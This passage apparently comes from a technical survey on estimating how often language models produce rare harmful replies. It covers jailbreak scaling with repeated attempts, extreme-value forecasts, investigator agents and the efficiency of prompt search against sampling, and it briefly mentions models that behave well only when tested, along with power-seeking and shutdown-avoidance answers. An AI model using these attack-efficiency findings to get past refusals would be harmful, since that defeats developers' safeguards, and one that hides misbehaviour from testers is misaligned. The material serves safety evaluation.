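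False alarms cause the opposite error by making safe requests look breakable, and they may have inflated Angell and colleagues' figures. Biroli's main judge flagged 4.4% of replies, but a blind human check found only 14% of its flags correct. By that judge's verdicts, even the hardest request for the smaller Qwen model had a success probability of around 1% per attempt, which false alarms alone could explain. HarmBench's classifier flagged 0.3% of the same replies, and people agreed with 79% of its flags. Biroli's law extrapolated either judge's verdicts well, but it may not forecast actual harm as accurately.

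### Other requests and other attackers

The exponent $\alpha$ depends on the attack method as well as the model. Across Feng and colleagues' twelve combinations, the fitted $\alpha$ ranged from 0.15 to 1.44. A hundred times more attempts would halve the failure rate at the lowest value and divide it by about 760 at the highest. For GPT-4.1-mini, changing the attack method under the same judge moved $\alpha$ from 0.16 to 0.99. The Beta distribution passed a statistical test of fit in nine of the twelve cases.

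Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their fitted values may change with the set of requests. Adding easy requests raises success at every $N$ but does not change the exponent, while adding very hard ones changes the forecast where there is least data. Their average error rose only from 1.7 to 2.1 points when they used 80 requests instead of 159, and to 2.9 with 40. But those smaller sets came from the same benchmark, so the test provides little evidence about other kinds of requests.

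When the total number of attempts is fixed, spreading them over more requests can make the estimate of $\alpha$ more accurate. In a simulation with 10,000 attempts in total, the estimate was most accurate with about 10 attempts at each of 1,000 requests.

The law also assumes independent attempts. Levi shows that correlated attempts can produce much the same curve as requests of varying difficulty, so a curve of average success isn't enough to tell which mechanism is at work. In Levi's model of correlated attempts, the $i$-th attempt counts for only $i^{-\kappa}$ of an independent one. With $\kappa=0.5$, 100 attempts count as about 19 independent ones, and 10,000 count as about 199. Fresh random draws from an unchanged prompt are independent by design, but an attacker who varies the prompt and draws several replies to each variant gets correlated results, because a poor variant makes all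 its replies less likely to succeed. An attacker who learns from each refusal may do better than the curve, and Kazdan and colleagues exclude such methods from their analysis.

On a commercial service, suppose each failed attempt carries a chance $d$ that the provider closes the account. The chance of a harmful reply before the account closes is then about

$$\frac{p}{p+d}.$$

With $p=10^{-4}$ and $d=0.01$, the chance of success before the account is blocked is about 1%, however many attempts the attacker plans. The attacker would need about 70 accounts for an even chance of success. None of these forecasts accounts for blocking, so for a well-policed service they describe what the model would do but overstate what one person could get from it. Blocking helps much less when the attempts come from many people. If 100,000 users each ask once, at the same $p$, about ten of them will get a harmful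 reply before the provider has any reason to block them.

### Whether newer models change the exponent

Further training can change the exponent $\alpha$ as well as the starting point. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) analyses a simple linear model in which failure after repeated attempts also follows a power law. Training this model reduces the share of cases with the lowest chance of success, so failure falls faster as attempts increase. This is useful when success means a correct answer, but safety training aims to push harmful requests towards $p=0$, so better safety training might lower $\alpha$.

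Biroli's results partly fit this. The safety-trained version of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had a much lower typical harm probability than the base version, and its spread in $\log p$ across requests was about five times as large. With a wider spread, some requests take a very large number of attempts to produce a harmful output, while others take only a few. However, Biroli tuned the strength of the attack separately for each model, so the comparison is rough.

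Feng and colleagues' figures are mixed on whether newer models have a lower $\alpha$. GPT-4.1-mini came out nine months after Llama-3.1-8B, and its $\alpha$ was lower in four of the six pairings of attack and judge but higher in the other two. The models come from different companies, so these differences may have nothing to do with age. Feng and colleagues left out the most expensive models of early 2026 to save money, and today's leading models are newer still. A tester who wants a forecast for one of them has to fit $\alpha$ again for that model, using the attack and requests relevant to the test.

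## Estimating and forecasting outputs too rare to observe

Repeated attempts at a fixed list of requests show how reliably a model refuses those requests. Developers also need to know about prompts that no tester has tried. Suppose one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) points out that a test of a million prompts will probably contain no such prompt, while ten billion prompts from users will contain about a hundred.

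*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to forecast how likely users' worst prompts are to produce a harmful reply, based on a test in which every reply was harmless. Most of the team worked at Anthropic.

### Forecasting the worst of many prompts

The method starts from a prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that one sampled reply to it shows a chosen behaviour. For harmful behaviour, this is the harm probability $p$. A single reply is either harmful or not, but $p$ might be $10^{-9}$ for one refused prompt and $10^{-3}$ for another. So even when a test produces no harmful replies, the values of $p$ can show which prompts were most likely to produce one, and how quickly the highest values rise as the test gets larger.

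Let $Q(n)$ be the value of $p$ that one prompt in $n$ exceeds. A test of 1,000 prompts gives a reasonable estimate of $Q(100)$, a rough one of $Q(1{,}000)$ and no direct information about $Q(100{,}000)$. To extrapolate, Jones and colleagues convert each $p$ into a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$ and can take any real value.

The extrapolation relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Let $S(s)$ be the share of prompts that score above $s$. If a tester draws $n$ prompts independently, the chance that none of them scores above $s$ is

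$$\bigl(1-S(s)\bigr)^n\approx e^{-nS(s)}.$$

Suppose that $S$ falls exponentially at high scores, so that $\ln S(s)=as+b$ with $a$ negative. Then $nS(s)=e^{as+b+\ln n}$, and multiplying $n$ by ten has the same effect as raising every score by $\ln 10/|a|$. The highest score follows a Gumbel distribution, which keeps its shape and moves up by this amount with every tenfold increase in prompts. A tester can therefore measure $a$ on a small set of prompts and use it to forecast how far the distribution will move for a larger set.

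A general theorem gives some reason to expect this. If the distribution of the highest of many independent values settles into a stable shape after rescaling, that shape belongs to one of three families, one of which is the Gumbel. But the theorem doesn't determine which family fits a language model's scores, or how many prompts it takes to get close. Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel by analogy with training. The logarithm of a model's prediction error falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of training effort, and picking the worst of $n$ prompts is also a kind of optimisation, with $n$ as the effort. The analogy is only suggestive, so the case for the method depends on how well it predicts.

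In practice, they fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and read off the score at $S=1/n$. In terms of probabilities, the fitted law is

$$-\ln Q(n)=C\,n^{-1/|a|},\qquad C=e^{b/a}.$$

For example, suppose the one-in-100 prompt has $p=e^{-20}$, or about $2\times10^{-9}$, and the one-in-1,000 prompt has $p=e^{-10}$, or about $5\times10^{-5}$. Going from one in 100 to one in 1,000 has halved $-\ln p$. If each further tenfold step halves it again, the one-in-10,000 prompt will have $p=e^{-5}$, or 0.7%, and the one-in-100,000 prompt will have $p=e^{-2.5}$, or 8%. A test that drew one reply to each of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have found nothing.

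### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested two kinds of behaviour. For misuse, they took 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological agents and had a Claude model without refusal training write 100,000 prompts for each. They computed the probability that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku or the base version of either would answer with one fixed sentence. A single pass through the model gives this probability exactly, however small. For misaligned actions, they wrote about 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions that set a model up for a job) and measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was to choose the worse answer to multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere.

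They fitted the line using between 100 and 1,000 prompts and compared its forecasts with results for 10,000 or more. The baseline was a bell curve fitted to all the scores, rather than a line fitted to the top ten. The table gives the average error as a factor, so 10 means ten times too high or too low.

| What they forecast | Line through the top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: highest $p$ among the prompts | 47 | 235 |
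| Misuse: share of prompts with $p$ above a threshold, using a keyword | 6 | 4,500 |
| Misuse: chance of at least one harmful reply | 19 | 330 |
| Misaligned answers: highest $p$ among the system prompts | 1.14 | 1.32 |
| Misaligned answers: share of system prompts with $p$ above one half | 11 | 12,500 |

The line was clearly better than the bell curve, but it was still off by a factor of 47 on average, which is large. When Jones and colleagues extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts of the highest $p$ were within a factor of ten, compared with 72% of forecasts over all settings. If that 72% and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The errors were at least mostly in the safer direction, since the line forecast too low only 34% of the time, while the bell curve did so 72% of the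 time.

A model can word the same answer in many ways, so the probability of one fixed sentence understates the risk. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts and counted the replies that contained a relevant keyword. Their forecasts of the highest $p$ were off by a factor of about 1.5, compared with about 3 for reusing the highest $p$ from the test. This experiment is closer to real use, though a keyword doesn't prove that a reply is correct or useful.

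Jones and colleagues also found that the chance of at least one harmful reply can be high even if no prompt is especially dangerous, because small probabilities add up over many prompts.

The longest forecasts extrapolated from 100 prompts to 90,000, a little under three orders of magnitude. Forecasting from 1,000 prompts to a billion would span six, which remains untested. Jones and colleagues expect the method to carry over because this is only a little further on a logarithmic scale. However, in one application they found that the forecasts were too high and that this bias grew with the distance extrapolated.

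### What the fitted line describes

Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, object that the law behind the forecasts may reflect differences in how much harm a dataset's prompts provoke more than variation in a model's outputs in any one situation. If so, the forecasts are less informative about the model than they appear. Pernice and Aranguri regard studying the two kinds of variation as complementary.

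Jones and colleagues measure or compute $p$ for each test prompt and use the line only to extrapolate from those prompts to others, so the slope depends on where the prompts came from. For example, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku write prompts aimed at the same outputs, and in their published example the highest $p$ rose faster with Sonnet's prompts. Their forecasts picked the better use of a fixed budget 63% of the time, or 79% when the results differed by more than a factor of 100. Always picking the more frequent winner would have been right 54% of the time.

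But the slope depends on the model as well as the source of prompts, because the same prompts have different harm probabilities in different models. Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and later prompts come from the same source, so the slope is useful to a developer whose test prompts come from ordinary users but much less useful against an attacker who adapts.

Even then, the test may miss a rare kind of prompt. Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real user prompts. They measured risk as the probability that a reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen because the error was large, a forecast for 2,050 prompts based on 250 was about 60 times too low.

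They trace such errors to three causes. Random noise in the top few scores tends to make the forecast too high, which may explain why most errors in Jones and colleagues' misuse tests were overestimates. A curved tail can push the forecast either way. The most serious cause is a kind of prompt that is too rare to appear in the test but common enough to appear in use. The fitted line then describes only the other kinds of prompt, and the forecast can be far too low. A better formula will not help if a model's scores on common prompts carry little information about its scores on the rare kind. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose fine-tuning the model itself until forecasts about it become accurate. On the toxic prompts, this typically cut the squared error for one small model to about a third.

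Angell and colleagues also applied extreme value theory to their paraphrased requests. They used 30% of the 7,725 prompts to predict the other 70%, so they extrapolated to a set only 2.3 times as large.

### The probability of a single token

Jones and colleagues could compute tiny probabilities because their main target was one fixed sentence. If many outputs or many prompts count as a hit, a tester has to estimate their total probability. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a simple version of this problem. They fed random strings of tokens to language models with one, two or four layers and asked how often a particular token would come next. They used greedy decoding, so all the randomness was in the prompt.

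To measure the true probabilities, they ran each model on $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) random prompts of each of eight kinds, such as English words or fragments of Python code. They kept target tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Each estimation method had a budget of $2^{16}$ (65,536) runs, which is usually too few for plain sampling to produce the target token even once.

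One approach was to search for prompts that make the model produce the token. The search samples prompts that raise the token's score more heavily than others, then corrects the estimate for this bias by importance sampling, here over prompts instead of replies. Wu and Hilton tried one version that adjusts each position in the prompt separately and another that changes one token at a time in a random walk, so that it can find combinations of tokens. Both need the model's weights to calculate how each change would affect the score. If they find no prompts that produce the token, the estimate is zero.

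The alternative, activation extrapolation, works without searching for hits. Activations are the numbers a network computes between input and output. Wu and Hilton recorded the last set of activations for many random prompts and split each into a part that points towards the target token and a remainder. If the two parts are independent, the first part from any prompt can be combined with the remainder from any other, so $n$ prompts give $n^2$ artificial combinations. With 65,536 prompts, that is again 4.3 billion. The estimate is the share of combinations in which the target token gets the highest score.

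Suppose the model outputs the token only when both parts are unusually large, and each part is that large for one prompt in 10,000. In a sample of 65,536 prompts, each part will be large enough about six or seven times, but almost certainly never both on the same prompt. Assuming the parts are independent gives an estimated probability of $10^{-8}$. If the two parts tend to be large together, the true probability could be far higher, and if they never are, it is zero.

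Prompt search gave the best estimates on average for all three models. Combining activations came second, and a simple bell curve was barely better than always guessing the same number. The version of the search that treats positions separately did better on the smaller models, while the random walk did better on the larger ones, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. These models are tiny by current standards, and a developer worried about a single token could just block it. The comparison also made every method look better than it would in real use, because many of the raw estimates were zero and Wu and Hilton rescaled them with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a real tester wouldn't know.

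### Splitting inside the network

Nikita Parulekar and Anqi Liu reran this benchmark in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* with a form of staged selection, which statisticians call multilevel splitting. Activations provide a measure of partial success, which text usually does not: the target token's score minus the highest score of any other token. The model outputs the target when this margin is above zero.

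At each stage, the program copies the activations with the highest margins and makes small random changes to the copies. This requires an assumption about how common unusual activations are. Parulekar and Liu rescaled the activations and fitted each coordinate with a curve that has heavier tails than a bell curve. In their tuning runs, using a bell curve instead typically made the loss about five times as high. The program can also reach activations that no real prompt produces.

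Whether splitting beat the combination method depended on how Parulekar and Liu scored the errors. Wu and Hilton had used a measure called the Itakura–Saito loss. For a true probability $q$ and an estimate $\hat q$, it is

$$\frac{q}{\hat q}-\ln\frac{q}{\hat q}-1.$$

The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. The combination method did best under this loss because it usually overestimates. Under a loss that penalizes errors in both directions equally on a logarithmic scale, splitting did better for all three models.

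Parulekar and Liu propose a more general loss that makes the choice explicit:

$$\int_q^{\hat q}(t-q)(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt.$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. With $\varepsilon$ near zero, $\alpha=2$ gives the Itakura–Saito loss, and $\alpha=1.5$ penalises overestimates and underestimates by the same factor equally. A developer deciding whether a catastrophic failure is rare enough may want a method that tends to overestimate its probability. Someone with limited time to investigate many possible faults may prefer the less biased method.

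The benchmark's "true" probabilities are uncertain for the rarest tokens. At a probability of $10^{-9}$, the model outputs the token on only about four of 4.3 billion prompts, so the measured probability has a typical error of nearly 50%.

Splitting can also work without access to a model's internals if the reply provides a graded score. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* uses the reply's length as that score. Its program uses a separate open model to turn random numbers into prompts, queries the target model, and keeps moving towards prompts with longer replies. It produced estimates from as few as 200 queries, but these depend heavily on the open model used to build the prompts, and the paper warns against reading them as rates in real use. OpenAI's deployment simulation measures behaviour on conversations like those of real users, but the paper notes that it loses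 precision when events become rare enough.

### Biased sampling of whole replies

Physicists have long needed to estimate how often molecules do something unusual. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) adapted the physicists' methods to whole texts. They gave one fixed opening to TinyStories-8M, a very small model that writes children's stories, and asked how often its 100-token continuation would be hard to read, according to a standard formula based on word and sentence length.

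Let $\phi(y)$ be the difficulty score of a text $y$. Dorman and colleagues sample from a tilted distribution,

$$\Pr\nolimits_\lambda(y\mid x)\propto e^{\lambda\phi(y)}\Pr(y\mid x),$$

in which a larger $\lambda$ favours harder texts. They get there with the same cut-and-rewrite procedure that Karan and Du used for sharpening. Because the model itself writes each new ending, its probabilities cancel out of the acceptance rule. For texts of equal length, the new text $y'$ replaces the old one with probability

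$$\min\left\{1,\;e^{\lambda[\phi(y')-\phi(y)]}\right\}.$$

The method therefore needs only the texts, not the weights or token probabilities, though the user must be able to have the model continue a partial reply. The program recovers the original probabilities by dividing out the known tilt. It combines runs at several values of $\lambda$ with ordinary samples and uses their overlap to put all the results on one scale.

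Dorman and colleagues compared this with 4.2 million ordinary continuations, which took about the same number of generated tokens. Ordinary sampling left many of the extreme score ranges empty, while the biased runs filled them and gave estimates orders of magnitude smaller than ordinary sampling could reach. They had no true values to compare with that far out, so they checked whether separate runs agreed and whether longer runs changed the answer. Doubling the length changed some of the most extreme estimates by nearly their own size, so these are probably right only to an order of magnitude.

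Many of the texts the formula rated hardest consisted of one syllable repeated dozens of times rather than sophisticated prose. The formula counted each repeated string as one enormous word. The model gave these texts fairly high probabilities, even though nothing in the training stories resembled them. Someone who saw only the estimate would have misunderstood what it measured.

Readability changes gradually, so the program can move towards harder texts in small steps. For properties that are nearly always absent, Dorman and colleagues recommend building a substitute measure that does change gradually. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) look for one in the model's internal representations. Their program samples only from the original model, but uses these representations to identify promising partial replies and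 regularly moves more of the budget to them. On safety-related tasks, they report more efficient and reliable estimates than with plain sampling.

### Extrapolating from a less safe version

Developers usually have a version of the model on which harmful replies are not rare, such as one with less safety training. Pernice and Aranguri use this to estimate the harm probability of the safer version. They took Qwen 3 4B and a copy that someone had altered to refuse much less, and blended the two models' token scores in different proportions. If $\alpha$ is the original model's share of the blend, the rate of compliance $P$ with a harmful request roughly followed

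$$\ln P(\alpha)\approx c+d\alpha$$

wherever compliance was below 50%. For example, if the blends comply 25%, 5% and 1% of the time at shares of 50%, 60% and 70%, extending the line to 100% gives 0.008% for the original model. A hundred replies per blend are enough to see the rates of 25% and 5%, but would almost certainly show nothing in the original.

Pernice and Aranguri tested their method on HarmBench requests that Qwen 3 4B had refused 100 times out of 100. The goal was to separate requests the model would answer at least once in 100,000 tries from those it wouldn't. The method matched plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer replies. This shows that the method can rank requests, which is easier than estimating each probability accurately. With 100,000 tries per request, the judge's false alarms could also have put many requests the model wouldn't answer in the wrong group.

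Their method also beat importance sampling, but the comparison was somewhat unfair because they drew the importance samples directly from the altered copy, whereas Angell and colleagues had tuned a blend to keep the two models close.

In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) checked a related method against measured rates. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write more secure code, then reversed the resulting change in its token probabilities and kept going past the starting model until insecure code became common. Programs judged the code rather than a language model.

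Their method needs only one labelled batch of replies, because the failures in it show how fast the failure rate is changing. The rate $P(\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ now measures how far they have reversed the change, is the sum of $p_\alpha(y)$ over all failing texts $y$. Differentiating its logarithm gives

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\ln P(\alpha)=\sum_{y\ \text{fails}}\frac{p_\alpha(y)}{P(\alpha)}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial\alpha}\ln p_\alpha(y).$$

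The fraction is the probability of $y$ among failures, so the slope is an average over the failures in the batch. Each term in that average comes from token probabilities the program has already computed. With the rate and the slope at one point, a tester can extrapolate the line back to the fine-tuned model. If 12% of replies fail at that point and each of five steps back cuts the rate by 80%, the fine-tuned model's estimated failure rate is about $4\times10^{-5}$.

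Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rates Reichherzer and colleagues measured by plain sampling. Each batch had 1,024 labelled replies, plus a larger number of unlabelled ones used to choose where to measure. Every target had at least five observed failures, and the rarest rates were a few in 100,000, so the tests don't show whether the line stays straight at lower rates.

Extrapolation did best when failures could take several forms. In one programming task, the altered model's batch contained none of the failing programs that the target model wrote. Importance sampling gives low estimates when the proposal misses some kinds of failure, and here they were more than 60 times too low, while extrapolation was only 31% too high. When the batch contained nearly every kind of failure, importance sampling was usually more accurate, and extrapolation was once five times too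 high. A tester can't tell in advance which case applies, but can compute both estimates from the same batch, and a large gap between them means that at least one is far off.

These methods require the token probabilities of both versions, which commercial developers have but outsiders usually don't. Developers could use the methods to learn more from their tests. Reichherzer and colleagues cite a study of training against scheming in which one kind of misconduct never appeared in 2,800 replies. By the $3/N$ rule, that result is compatible with a rate as high as about one in a thousand.

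### Estimating a probability without finding an example

Wu and Hilton give an extreme case in which a tester can know an output's probability without being able to produce the output. Suppose a model scrambles its input into a 256-bit code using SHA-256, a standard hash function. Treating the code as random gives any particular output a probability of $2^{-256}$ without any computation. But nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a chosen code.

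Prompt search and biased sampling of replies produce real examples along with their estimates, but the activation methods return only a number. Jones and colleagues' forecast might indicate that one prompt in 100,000 has an 8% chance of a harmful reply, but it would not identify that prompt. Extrapolation from a less safe version of the model produces harmful replies, but they come from that version and may not be the kind the safer model would give.

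An estimate without an example is hard to check, but it could help where search fails. Wu and Hilton are partly concerned with a model that behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested. A tester who can't guess what would make it misbehave might still estimate what fraction of a broad range of inputs would. Developers could then train the model to lower the estimate. If the estimate is based on search, this amounts to finding bad prompts and training on them, which is already common practice. Training against an estimate based on activations might reduce failures that nobody has found, which is why Wu and Hilton remain interested in the approach even though it did worse in their tests.

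An example without an estimate proves that a failure is possible, but an optimiser may have found a prompt that no user would send, and may have missed others that users will send. Someone who wants the harmful text cares only about the example. For that person, a very low estimate is mainly a reason to search for a better prompt instead of drawing more samples.

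## Searching automatically over prompts

Drawing more samples after one prompt raises the chance of getting a particular output at most in proportion to the number of draws. Changing the prompt can raise it much more, because an output that is nearly impossible after one prompt may be common after another. Some of Angell and colleagues' paraphrases had this effect, though they weren't designed to. In prompt search, a program looks for such prompts deliberately. It proposes prompts, measures how probable the chosen output is after each one, and uses the results to propose better prompts.

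### Rare prompts and rare replies

An output can be rare because few people send the prompts that lead to it, or because the model seldom gives it even after those prompts. If $U(x)$ is the share of users' prompts that are $x$, the chance of meeting a behaviour $S$ in ordinary use is

$$\Pr(S)=\sum_x U(x)\,\Pr(S\mid x).$$

The table uses invented numbers for a single harmful behaviour.

| Kind of prompt | Share of prompts | Chance per reply | Product | Cases in a billion prompts |
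|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests | nearly 1 | $10^{-10}$ | $10^{-10}$ | 0.1 |
| An awkward wording | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-5}$ | $10^{-9}$ | 1 |
| An unusual personal situation | $10^{-7}$ | 0.3 | $3\times10^{-8}$ | 30 |
| Machine-made gibberish | $10^{-30}$ | 0.9 | $9\times10^{-31}$ | about 0 |

Users would see about 31 cases, 30 of them from the unusual situation. A tester who resamples everyday requests will almost certainly miss that situation, because the prompt itself is rare. A search that looks only for the highest chance of a harmful reply will also miss it and return the gibberish. That would suit someone who wants only the harmful text, but a developer needs to know that chance multiplied by how often the prompt occurs.

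By Bayes' rule, the share of all cases that come from prompt $x$ is $U(x)\Pr(S\mid x)/\Pr(S)$. A developer's ideal search would produce prompts in these proportions, so about 96% of its prompts here would describe the unusual situation.

### Investigator agents

Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained a language model to do roughly this. Their "investigator" receives a target output $y$ and writes a prompt $x$ meant to produce it. If $I(x\mid y)$ is the probability that the investigator writes $x$, training maximises the average of

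$$\ln\Pr(y\mid x)-\beta_1\ln I(x\mid y)+\beta_2\ln\Pr(x).$$

The first term rewards prompts that make the target output probable. The second rewards variety, since it is larger when the investigator spreads its probability over many prompts. The third keeps out gibberish by rewarding prompts that are probable under the target model.

With both weights set to 1, the average for a given $y$ equals $\ln\Pr(y)$ minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the investigator's prompts and $\Pr(x\mid y)$. The average is highest when the two distributions match, so a perfect investigator would sample prompts from $\Pr(x\mid y)$, as given by Bayes' rule. However, $\Pr(x)$ measures a prompt's fluency, which is only a stand-in for how often people send it. In an experiment on reproducing web text, Li and colleagues also set the weights to 0.6 for variety and 0.1 for fluency, which favours effective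 prompts over realistic ones.

The investigator first learned to guess the opening of a passage from its continuation, using a million examples. Its prompts were on the right topic but often failed to produce the target. Further training rewarded the more effective prompts, but it also taught some investigators to copy the target into the prompt and tell the model to repeat it. In the web-text experiment, the measure of variety fell from 0.90 to 0.40. Li and colleagues then trained a series of investigators, each penalised for prompts like those of its predecessors. Together, these investigators scored 1.43 for variety and produced the best top-scoring prompts.

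Li and colleagues also tried targets described in words, with a language model as judge. The targets were 3,600 false answers to questions about common misconceptions and 3,804 descriptions of disordered behaviour from a psychiatric manual. With 25 candidate prompts per target, the investigator models got Llama-3.1 8B to show 85% of the misconceptions and 81% of the behaviours. They had already reached 82% and 76% before the later rounds of their training, so most of the success came from making 25 plausible guesses per target. The absolute rates are also doubtful, because the judge was the same Llama model being tested.

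Prompts developed against Llama-3.1 8B succeeded on every request in a set of 50 harmful requests. When Li and colleagues tried those prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 26% succeeded. The investigator had started from real users' chats, which may include attacks that people wrote. When it started from synthetic chats instead, the success rate stayed at 100% for Llama but fell to zero for Claude.

### A lower bound on rare behaviour

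Training an investigator is difficult when the behaviour is very rare. Suppose it appears in one in a billion replies to one prompt and one in a million replies to another. A hundred replies to each will almost certainly contain no examples, so the investigator gets no reward for the better prompt.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab where several of the investigators' developers work, addressed this in its 2025 study *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models*. Transluce samples from a separate proposal model to get a smoother reward, as Schwettmann explains in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*. The resulting propensity bound (PRBO) is a lower bound on how often and how strongly a model's replies meet a criterion written in plain language, according to a summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page.

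Chowdhury (2025) calls the PRBO a variational lower bound, which is a standard tool in statistics. Let $r(y)$ be the judge's score for a reply, above 0 and at most 1, and let $Q$ be the proposal model. The average score can be rewritten as in importance sampling. Because the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms,

$$\ln \mathbb{E}_{y\sim \Pr(\cdot\mid x)}[r(y)]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}\bigl[\ln r(y)+\ln\Pr(y\mid x)-\ln Q(y\mid x)\bigr].$$

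Computing the right-hand side requires only replies from $Q$, all of which can show the behaviour. With an ideal proposal model, its value would be about −20.7 for the one-in-a-billion prompt and −13.8 for the one-in-a-million prompt, so the investigator can learn that the second prompt is better before the original model has produced an example of the behaviour.

A better proposal model gives a tighter bound. Suppose the one-in-a-million behaviour has a hundred equally likely wordings and the proposal model produces just one of them. The bound then corresponds to one in a hundred million. A high value is good evidence that the behaviour is common after that prompt, if the judge is right, but a low value may just mean that the proposal model is poor.

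Transluce used the bound on open models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The agents found ordinary-seeming prompts that led models to encourage self-harm. Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) later catalogued more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in six newer open models in *WeirdChat*. They estimated each pattern's rate by resampling replies, and the rates ranged from 1% to nearly 100%. Some patterns are fairly harmless, such as inventing a name for the user, but others are dangerous.

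Automated search also finds the judge's mistakes. An early version of the self-harm judge counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful, and Chowdhury and colleagues report that searches often exploit such mistakes, especially when the real behaviour is hard to find. They had people review the replies the search found, and revised the judge's instructions until its labels consistently matched the reviewers'. This is a better safeguard than testing a judge on ordinary replies, because a search concentrates on replies the judge gets wrong.

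Each of these rates is the chance of getting the output in one reply to a prompt that a search has found. Schwettmann acknowledges that the methods don't show how likely the situations are in the real world. Transluce's remedies are to use real conversations, where a tester has them, or to simulate users realistically. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users who were suicidal, psychotic or manic. Leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly, but most were too willing to help with tasks such as farewell notes, even when the user's distress should have been apparent. Simulated users make it possible to compare models in this way, but the rates apply to real users only as far as the simulated ones resemble them.

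### Dividing a budget between searching and sampling

Searching for a better prompt uses compute that could go to sampling from the current one. Suppose one search step uses as much compute as 92 samples. If the current prompt has a harm probability of 1%, 92 samples have a 60% chance of producing at least one harmful reply, so another search step is probably a waste. If the harm probability is one in a million, that chance falls to about one in 10,000, and a step that finds a much better prompt is worth far more than the samples.

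In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off for five published search methods, using 100 harmful requests and four open models with up to 8 billion parameters. One search step took between 35 and 392 times as much computation as one sample. Researchers had usually used nearly all their computation for searching and then judged a single greedy reply. The most efficient way to match the harm found that way was to take 100 to 200 samples and far fewer search steps, which reduced the computation by up to a factor of 100. With total computation held equal, adding samples raised the success rate by up to 37 percentage points.

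The results for Llama-3.1-8B show that searching was still useful even when sampling was an option. The compute figures in the table assume that each search step takes as much computation as 92 samples, which is Beyer and colleagues' figure for this kind of search. The searches use the better of two objectives.

| Method | Approximate cost, in samples | Requests with a harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
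| 50 samples, no search | 50 | 46% |
| 1,000 samples, no search | 1,000 | 65% |
| 5 search steps, then 50 samples | 510 | 64% |
| 250 search steps, then 50 samples | 23,050 | 84% |

A short search did about as well as 1,000 plain samples with roughly half the computation. The long search got harmful outputs for more requests, but it used 23 times as much computation as the largest run of plain sampling, so we can't tell which method is better when both use that much.

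The judge was StrongREJECT's, and its false alarms probably inflate the benefit of sampling somewhat.

Only one of the five methods consistently found prompts that worked better than its starting prompt, and a second did so to a lesser extent. Much of the others' success seems to have come from repeated tries. Even the best method mainly reduced refusals. Among replies that were not refusals, the severely harmful share hardly changed during the search.

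### Whether the prompt reveals the behaviour or supplies it

When a search gets a harmful reply, it may have found a situation in which the model tends to behave badly, or it may have written the harmful content into the prompt. For example, if a prompt spells out a threat and tells the model to repeat it, the reply shows only that the model can copy text.

Two of Li and colleagues' published examples fall on different sides of this distinction. In the first, the target was the myth that red angers bulls. The investigator's prompt was a question about the visual and auditory cues matadors use, and the model's answer brought up the colour of the cape, which the prompt hadn't mentioned. In the second, the target was the claim that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires. The prompt was in the voice of someone who had been bitten and was already changing, and the model continued the story.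 The judge counted both responses as hallucinations, but the second looks more like a model going along with fiction.

Beyer and colleagues' finding about refusals is some evidence that searches reveal harmful behaviour the model already has more than they introduce it through the prompts. If the prompts had introduced the harm, the replies that complied should have become more severe as the search went on, but they did not. The finding concerns open requests for something harmful, so it is weaker evidence about behaviours such as encouraging self-harm, where the worry is that the model does it unasked.

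Searching over prompts may not reproduce the rare replies a model gives in ordinary sampling. For *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) drew a billion replies from a small Qwen model, 50 million for each of 20 prompts, and picked out those with some easily checked feature, such as a profane word. They compared these genuine rare replies with replies produced by other methods, including adding instructions written by a language model. Adding instructions took little computation, but the replies remained very different from the genuine ones, however much computation went into choosing the instructions. Fine-tuning the model on genuine examples eventually produced more similar replies, but only after about a million runs of the model, many of them used to find examples by ordinary sampling.

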